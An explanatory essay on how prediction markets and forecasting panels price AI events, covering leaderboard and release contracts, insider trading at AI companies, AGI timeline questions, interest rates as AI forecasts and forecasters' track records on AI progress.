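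Other leaderboards can produce a different order. Kalshi has a contract on which company will lead LiveBench's coding score on 31 December 2026, which 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) described in August. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was then first with 85.99 points, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 83.94, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was 16th. Newer models may explain part of Google's stronger position in October, but a coding test and a popularity vote also measure different skills. The result of a popularity vote also depends on who votes. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) observed that platforms other than Scale AI's mostly attract technology enthusiasts.

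On the LiveBench contract, the bid for Anthropic was close to 60 cents, while an eight-member panel gave Anthropic a median chance of 35% and OpenAI 36.7%. Seven of the eight thought a new coding model from OpenAI was the event most likely to change the ranking. Traders may have put too much weight on Anthropic's two-point lead with four months to go, but no scored record showed that the panel forecast better. The average of the market and panel figures for Anthropic, about 48%, would have been a reasonable estimate.

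That contract is also unsuited to a method that works for elections, scaling the prices so they add up to $1. It lists nine companies, and all nine contracts pay nothing if any other company wins. This was a real possibility because an unlisted company, Abacus.AI, had the fifth-place model. The panel put the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5%. If that estimate is right, the nine prices should add up to about 90 cents, and scaling them up to $1 would make every listed company look too likely to win.

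### When a contract and a headline mean different things

AI contracts don't seem to have produced a major public dispute over resolution yet, but one could arise. The law firm Steptoe describes this kind of dispute in a Kalshi market on who would perform at the Super Bowl, where millions of dollars depended on whether Cardi B's appearance counted as performing.

The word "released" could cause similar trouble. Under the Polymarket contract on Gemini 3.0, an open beta or a waiting list that anyone could join counted as a release, but a closed beta did not. A product with another name could also count if it was "recognized as a successor to Gemini 2.0". Most launches would be easy to judge, but a limited release under an unexpected name might not be.

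Anthropic listed on 19 November, and its shares closed 17% above the offer price, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That implies a value of about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. The two figures are almost exactly the ends of the band that traders favoured. Which contract pays depends on whether the rules use the offer price or the closing price, and on how they count the shares.

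A Kalshi contract on the Millennium Prize is even easier to misread, because it pays only when the Clay Mathematics Institute announces an award. The institute's rules normally require a published solution to stand for two years first. In mid-2026, Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* showed a 3% chance of an award before 2027 and 13% before 2028. Within months, AI had helped to solve two of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed). Still, 3% may have been a good price, or even too high, because of the two-year wait.

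The contract's rules also require a "positive proof as originally stated" and exclude disproofs. OpenAI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations can fail. The institute's official version of the problem accepts such a result as a solution, even though it sounds like a disproof. If the institute awards the prize for this result, traders could reasonably disagree about whether it counts.

### What prices implied before the events of 2026

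The clearest failure of foresight was on the Riemann hypothesis. In late 2025, Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave an 86% chance to "no proof" and 8% to a proof by humans and AI together, but trading was light, with only 363 units of play money bet. In spring 2026, Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 3%. OpenAI didn't find the first proof, so that low forecast looks good, but it didn't indicate whether somebody else would.

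In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that forecasters on Metaculus, which has no trading, had expected a proof in about 2035, and as recently as July had expected it in the 2040s. He adds that many of them rarely update their answers, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026.

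Claude, an AI forecaster, did no better. Asked for the probability of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and added that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. A proof did appear in that window, giving Claude a log score of 7.6 (lower is better), compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. Claude later said its biggest mistake was not considering why someone was asking, since the question itself was a hint that a proof might already exist.

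Traders then changed their minds about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Kalshi's price for a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. The odds moved from 19 to 1 against to better than even, so traders treated the week's news as at least 19 times as likely if a resolution was coming before 2028 as if it wasn't. The evidence could have been that strong if AI had suddenly shown it could solve almost any famous problem. More likely, the old price was too low, the new one was too high, or both. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low but has no strong opinion on the new one. He thinks the 16% chance of a verified answer before 2027, which was then 37 days away, is too high, and the prices for several later years are too low.

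Bettors on Manifold were less pessimistic about AI on a broader question, *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* In spring 2026, they put the chance at 29% for before 2027 and 42% for before 2028. But they also put it at 68% for before 2032 and 66% for before 2033, which can't both be right, because the later deadline includes the earlier one. There was so little betting that nobody had corrected the mistake.

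Prices were more useful before Anthropic's listing. The difference between one date's price and the next gives the chance of a listing on a particular day. Traders put a third of the total probability on two days, with 14% on 19 November, when Anthropic listed, and 19% on 20 November. They could read the company's prospectus and reports that it planned a mid-November debut, so this isn't evidence of secret knowledge. They still gave a 32% chance that Anthropic wouldn't list in 2026. That may have been too cautious or a fair allowance for a sudden fall in the stock market, and it's impossible to tell which from one listing.

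These cases are all famous, so they can't show how accurate AI contracts usually are. That would take a calibration study, and there doesn't seem to be one for AI contracts alone. Le groups technology launches on Polymarket with celebrity events and meme markets in an "Other" category, which contains 42.5% of the Polymarket markets in the study. Even if prices in that category were perfectly calibrated, that would be weak evidence about AI contracts.

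A record will take time to build. In the earlier example, where a market gives 60% and a model gives 50%, it took about 380 independent contests to tell them apart. A monthly ranking would take 32 years to provide that many, and longer in practice, because the same company often leads for months, so the monthly results aren't independent. Researchers could build a record faster by combining many kinds of AI contract, as long as they don't count ten contracts on one product launch as ten independent results.

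### Staff who know the answer

Nobody knows the result of an election before people vote, but hundreds of employees may know when their company plans to release an AI model. Some will have seen its benchmark scores, and a few can delay the release. This gives them an advantage that other bettors can't match through research.

In December 2025, several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. It released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* (2025). These accounts may have belonged to insiders, or to people who had followed rumours and guessed well. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that the analytics company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions around OpenAI events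 since March 2023, based on signs such as new accounts making large bets. Those signs are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but a reckless newcomer with no inside information would show much the same ones.

OpenAI fired an employee who, according to an internal message, had used the company's confidential information on prediction markets. WIRED reported the firing in a story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI says its ban on staff using such information for personal gain covers prediction markets. The Information reports that more companies are extending their share-trading rules to cover these markets too.

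The largest known case at a technology company involves Google. In May 2026, police arrested Michele Spagnuolo, a 36-year-old software engineer there. US prosecutors charged him with offences including commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, as Allyn reported in *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he used internal search data to bet on what people were looking up on Google. Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026) quotes the complaint's description of the information as "confidential and valuable". The allegations concern search trends, not AI, but someone with early access to a model's scores would have the same kind of advantage.

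According to the complaint, Spagnuolo kept trading as the data changed. Fortune (2026) reports that he first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar to be the year's most searched person, then placed new bets when the internal figures later showed the singer D4vd in the lead. If that is true, his trades pushed prices toward the right answer at other traders' expense.

*Prediction Markets Redux* describes this as a conflict between the two purposes of these markets. Insider trading probably improves the forecasts, but it makes betting unfair for everyone else. The unfairness can eventually harm the forecasts too. Suppose a trader posts offers on whether a model will come out by Friday, and outsiders consider it a coin toss. A share m of incoming orders comes from insiders, who always pick the right side, and everyone else buys or sells at random. To break even, the trader has to charge buyers more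 than 50 cents and pay sellers less:

ask = (1 + m) ÷ 2

bid = (1 − m) ÷ 2

If insiders place 10% of the orders, the bid is 45 cents and the ask is 55. If they place 40%, the quotes are 30 and 70. An outsider who has done some research and puts the chance at 60% would buy at 55 cents but not at 70, so the price never reflects her information.

Insiders' information reaches the price quickly. When they place 10% of the orders, each purchase should multiply the odds by 1.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.22, so it takes ten more purchases than sales to raise the price from 50 cents to 88. When they place 40%, it takes only three more purchases than sales to raise it to 93. A market full of insiders can therefore be very accurate once they have something to trade on. Before then, or when the company hasn't decided, the price contains little information and outsiders may already have left. Even false rumours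 of insiders can widen the gap between bid and ask.

The exchanges have reason to worry about losing those customers. *'Survival is at stake'* (ABC News, 2026) describes their efforts to curb insider trading, and *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (Hong, 2026) reports that by August Kalshi was trying to prove that it polices the practice. If enforcement works, more outsiders may trade, but prices will probably take longer to reflect release dates that only staff know.

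### Which of these prices to use

A market price is most useful for forecasting a release or a company listing within the next few weeks, when the contract defines the event clearly and the gap between bid and ask is only a few cents. Outsiders can trade on public plans and rumours, and insiders may trade on private information, properly or not. If the price of a contract on a launch by Friday jumps from 40 to 80 cents without any news, a customer planning around that launch should take the jump seriously, provided more than a few hundred dollars was traded.

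Market prices on AI model rankings are reasonable forecasts of a particular leaderboard on a particular day. Someone choosing a model for work should ignore them and compare the models on that work. An investor who wants to know which company is ahead in research should also look at results from unreleased models, which don't appear in these rankings.

A contract on an AI law is best treated like any other political contract, because the outcome depends mainly on legislators. The price of a contract on a scientific breakthrough is weak evidence unless serious money is trading, and a very low price is no reason to rule the breakthrough out. A 3% price in a market with only a few hundred units of play money may just mean that nobody has considered the question for months.

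## AI questions that take years to settle

Exchanges and forecasting sites also publish forecasts on much larger AI questions. The most quoted forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work as well as people do. Others are about explosive economic growth and human extinction. None of these questions has the quick, clear results that let people check election prices.

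### What counts as AGI

Kalshi has a contract on when OpenAI will achieve AGI. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, the version with the latest deadline pays "If OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI by Dec 31, 2029". In spring 2026, the price was 15 cents for an announcement before 2027, 26 cents for one before 2028 and 44 cents for one before 2030.

The rule doesn't define AGI, so these prices reflect the chance that OpenAI will announce it. OpenAI might announce AGI early for the publicity, or build it and call it something else. If a rival built AGI first, the contract would pay nothing.

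The prices also imply that the annual chance of an announcement falls after 2026, although it should rise as AI improves. A 15% chance over roughly the last eight months of 2026 is equivalent to about 20% a year, but the prices for later dates imply only about 13% a year from 2027 to 2029. The 2026 contract was therefore probably overpriced, unless traders saw a particular reason for OpenAI to make the claim that year.

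A stricter Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to pass a demanding Turing test, score well on knowledge and coding benchmarks, and assemble a model Ferrari. In February 2025 the median forecast was April 2030, with a quarter of the probability before October 2026 and a quarter after April 2038. By March 2026 the forecast was September 2032.

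AI improved quickly over those 13 months, yet the expected date became more than two years later. Forecasters may have decided that the robotics would take longer than the rest, or the roughly 300 people who joined during that time may have been more sceptical. The forecast for a companion question on a "weakly general" system has moved both earlier and later. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a forecast of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast from early 2020. By December 2024, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was December 2026.

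Even the strict definition may not be strict enough. Bettors in a tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance that it is at 76%. The market's creator will settle it by judging whether the first system to meet the definition seems general enough to call AGI.

Kalshi's 44% chance before 2030 and Metaculus's median of 2032 therefore can't be compared directly. Quoting either without its definition could mislead readers.

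### Waiting years for a single result

Someone who bought the 44-cent contract in April 2026 might wait until January 2030 for the $1 payout. If savings earn 4% and the exchange pays no interest, that price is consistent with any probability from 35% to 51%, by the discounting method described earlier. If Kalshi pays interest on stakes within a percentage point of the savings rate, the range shrinks to between 42% and 46%.

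Interest does little to make research worthwhile, though. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on one new OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million. Someone who understands AI can collect on a release within weeks and bet the winnings on the next one, whereas an AGI contract may tie up the same money for years.

AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can check how often AGI contracts priced at 44 cents pay out. If a rival forecaster puts the chance at 22%, an announcement before 2030 would favour the market's 44% by 2 to 1, and no announcement would favour the rival by about 1.4 to 1. After nearly four years, readers would still have little idea which forecaster to trust.

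Extinction is harder to forecast with a market. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out by 2050 is worthless because nobody could collect, so its price should be close to zero whether the risk is 0.1% or 50%. Forecasts without money have the same flaw. Metaculus forecasters put the human population five years after AGI at 8.79 billion, but a forecaster who expected extinction would gain nothing by saying so, since nobody would be left to score the answer.

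Two people can still bet on extinction if the one who thinks it more likely gets the money up front. Say a borrower thinks there is a 20% chance that the world will end within ten years, and a lender thinks there is none. At 4% interest, the lender needs $148 in ten years for every $100 lent today. The borrower would agree to repay up to $185, because she expects to have to repay only 80% of the time. Any repayment between those amounts suits both, provided the lender trusts her to have the money. If enough people borrowed and spent for this reason, interest rates would rise.

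### Reading interest rates as an AI forecast

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save now. If they expect it to kill them, savings are useless. In both cases borrowers would have to offer a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, to persuade anyone to lend. In its simplest form, the relationship is

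r = ρ + g ÷ σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. People's impatience, ρ, includes the chance that they won't be alive to spend their savings. The parameter σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30%, their threshold for transformative AI, gives 31%. An extinction risk of 1% a year would add about one percentage point to the real rate.

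Chow and colleagues also looked at inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real yields tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. In an earlier post, they noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were radically underestimating it.

Low rates are strong evidence against a confident expectation of transformative AI, but much weaker evidence against a modest chance of it. The table applies the same formula to a 30-year bond, assuming 1% growth for 20 years and then a possible jump to 30%.

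| Chance of the jump | 30-year real yield |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 10.9% |

A 10% chance raises the yield by only a third of a percentage point, because the bond's price is an average of its value in each possible future. People who are already rich value an extra dollar very little, so nearly all of the price comes from the ordinary future. A 10% chance of extinction within the 30 years would raise the yield by almost the same amount. An investor couldn't tell from the yield whether the market expected wealth or extinction, and many ordinary events also move yields by a third of a point.

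Interest rates might not rise even if investors expect transformative AI, for several reasons. One is that uncertainty makes people save more as a precaution. Chow and colleagues account for this by subtracting Var ÷ 2σ² from the rate, where Var is the variance of growth. If σ is 1 and the standard deviation of growth is 20 percentage points, this lowers the rate by two points, which would cancel out a two-point rise in expected growth.

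The effect on interest rates also depends on the kind of growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues acknowledge a related exception. If AI creates goods that nobody can buy today, people may still want extra money however rich they become, so they would have no reason to save less. Rates would also stay the same if people cared only about their income relative to everyone else's. Neither exception removes the effect of extinction risk, although critics doubt that frightened people would stop saving, since they could plan for the chance that they survive.

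*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) predicts an even larger rise in interest rates. In its model, a household's share of the gains from AI depends on its wealth when AI arrives. Competition to build up that wealth would push one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

### What bonds and shares have done

Thirty-year inflation-linked US bonds yielded roughly 1.5% in early 2023 and roughly 2.5% in 2025. In the example above, a one-point rise would require a chance of a little over a quarter. But heavier government borrowing or tighter monetary policy could also produce that rise.

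*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tried to separate AI from other causes by examining US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus's forecast date for general AI moved earlier. The falls were larger than chance would readily explain, and no three releases accounted for them.

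This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues would predict from good news about AI progress. Under the standard model, the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi also list explanations compatible with rising growth. The gains might go to wealthy people who save most of them, for example in government bonds, or the households that buy safe bonds might expect to lose out. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that investors may not be lowering their growth expectations. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Kung and his co-authors' explanation is that faster growth improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer.

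According to Andrews and Farboodi, a follow-up paper, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open ones, whose weights anyone can download. Bond investors do seem to react to AI news, but until economists agree on what a fall in yields means, nobody can use one to estimate when AGI will arrive.

Share prices have moved much further. On 10 October 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) showed the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, at 30,928, nearly three times its level at the end of 2022. Investors evidently expect large profits from AI, but a company can earn those by taking business from rivals, without explosive economic growth.

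Even explosive growth might not raise share prices. It increases future profits, but it also raises the interest rate that investors use to discount them. With σ at 0.5, each extra point of growth adds two points to the interest rate, so shares overall could fall on news of faster growth. Fear of extinction would also lower them. The 6% on Polymarket doesn't measure these effects, because it concerned only whether a "bubble" would burst before January.

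### Forecasters' record on AI progress

Forecasts of AI milestones now have a track record, though mostly on tests and contests. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

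| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress. The ratios in the four rows multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but the rows aren't independent, because underestimating language models would be enough to get all four wrong. Across the 38 questions with known answers, on AI and other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

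The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to be capturing at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat the rule either.

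A later survey had more mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, recruited mainly through X and a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
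| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The revenue forecast was only about half the true figure. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have produced only $19 billion. People were enthusiastic about AI but still underestimated its sales. Their enthusiasm may have led them to overestimate how much the public would worry.

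Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Several of its forecasts looked too low almost immediately. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard coding test would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant five correct answers.

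In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median as 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts didn't expect eight hours until 2030. In November the evaluator METR reported that a similar measure, based on 50% success, was doubling every 3.6 months. If the 80% measure grew at the same rate, it would have passed eight hours in October 2026.

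AI progress in mathematics was even faster. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI did so within about a year, first with Navier–Stokes and then with the Riemann hypothesis. Most of the experts had evidently not expected it so soon.

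In recent years, forecasts have usually underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve, though early tallies exaggerate the pattern. If a forecast predicts a milestone for 2030, it can be proved too slow as soon as a model reaches that milestone, but it can't be proved too fast until 2030. Forecasters haven't always underestimated progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded an older expert survey on 32 AI milestones and judged its forecasts "just right" overall.

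These studies don't compare their forecasters with market prices on the same questions, so they can't show whether markets would have done better. There is little reason to assume they would have, because the small markets on mathematics described earlier were also too slow.

### Asking about something sooner

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. One response is to trade contracts on earlier events that should change people's estimates of the long-run outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to identify such events with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Together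 they looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their beliefs the most.

An indicator can be turned into a long-run forecast with this formula:

P(AGI) = P(indicator) × P(AGI if it happens) + P(no indicator) × P(AGI if it doesn't)

A contract on whether AI will complete month-long software projects by the end of 2027 might trade at 40 cents. If a reader would put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 60% after a Yes and 25% after a No, her forecast today should be 39%. The market provides only the 40%, and even a perfect price won't correct her forecast if her 60% and 25% are wrong. Errors compound when a forecast depends on a longer chain of events. Four steps with an 80% chance each give an overall chance of 41%, but if the true chance of each is 70%, the overall chance is 24%.

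A single indicator is also unlikely to settle a large disagreement. To raise a sceptic's probability of catastrophe from 0.12% to 20%, an event would have to be about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A good record on short-run questions doesn't show whose long-run view to trust either. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about extinction.

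Indicator contracts are still useful because they resolve soon enough to attract traders and build a track record. They also show a reader when events are moving faster than she assumed.

### Conditional prices and causes

A conditional contract applies only if some other event happens first. If that event doesn't happen, the exchange cancels the trades and returns the money. A government that wants to know whether a licensing law for AI would prevent accidents could compare the price of a contract on "a deadly AI accident by 2032, if the law passes" with the price of a contract on the same accident if the law fails.

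That comparison can give the wrong answer even when both prices are accurate. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Fast progress carries a 10% risk of an accident and slow progress a 1% risk, and the law would halve either risk. But fast progress frightens legislators, so the law has an 80% chance of passing if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. The contracts should then trade at 4.1 cents if the law passes and 2.8 cents if it doesn't. Comparing these prices would suggest that the law makes an accident more likely, when it actually halves the risk.

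The prices are correct as forecasts. Someone who hears that the law has passed should expect more accidents, because its passage suggests that progress is fast. To measure the law's effect, a government would need to use something like a random draw to decide whether it takes effect, and traders would need to know this in advance, but few legislatures would agree to such a draw.

The same caution applies to conditional forecasts made without money. On Metaculus, forecasters gave a 35% chance of universal basic income five years after AGI. That doesn't show AGI makes it more likely, since they might give a similar chance without AGI. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) surveyed eight experts and ten superforecasters on what would follow from several hypothetical AI results. Answers like these are most useful for interpreting a result when it arrives, which doesn't require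 knowing the cause.

### Paying for other people's later answers

Question writers can also get around a vague or distant event by letting people decide the answer. The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. That question has a clear answer, but the answer depends on one man's opinion. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would, and experts gave 9%.

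LEAP instead counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of its own panellists agree that a commercial system meets a written definition. The system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. Together, these answers imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

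The same method could pay traders on extinction risk without waiting to see whether extinction happens. A contract bought today could pay out in 2028 according to the panel's estimate at that time. But traders would then be predicting the panel's opinion. Someone who believes the risk is 20% and expects the panel to say 2% should sell at any price above 2 cents, so the price would not reflect her own view of the risk.

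Such questions are also easy to misread. A forecaster who says that 30% of a panel will call AI progress "rapid" is predicting how the panel will split, not giving a 30% chance of rapid progress. She may be certain that "rapid" will be a minority view. The first LEAP report contained a confusion of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute revised both the report and its announcement after readers pointed it out, according to comments on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

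### What to use instead of a price

The recent trend is the best starting point for forecasting a benchmark score or another measurable ability over the next year or two. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament didn't beat it, and LEAP's experts have repeatedly fallen behind it. A busy market with clear rules is a good second source. If a panel's median is well below the trend, its reasons are worth reading, but a test's apparent difficulty has been a poor reason to forecast below the trend.

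A forecast of when AGI will arrive is more useful as a range of dates with a stated definition than as a single year. Kalshi's traders gave a 44% chance that AGI would be announced by the end of 2029, while the forecasts of LEAP's experts imply about a 20% chance that AGI, as they define it, will arrive by the end of 2039. The two figures shouldn't be averaged because they describe different events. LEAP's definition is the better starting point for someone worried about office jobs, but AGI may arrive earlier than the panel expects, because its short-run forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress.

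A published model can help with that adjustment. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The original version of the model relied on METR's measurements of task length. A reader who expects that trend to slow can look up how much the forecast depends on it, which isn't possible with a market price.

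Betting markets offer no usable price for human extinction, and informed people's estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than 100. Anyone deciding whether to pay for a precaution can check whether it is worth the money if the risk is 0.12% and if it is 20%. If it is worth paying for at both or at neither, the decision doesn't depend on which estimate is right. Otherwise, the arguments behind the two estimates deserve more attention than any average of them.
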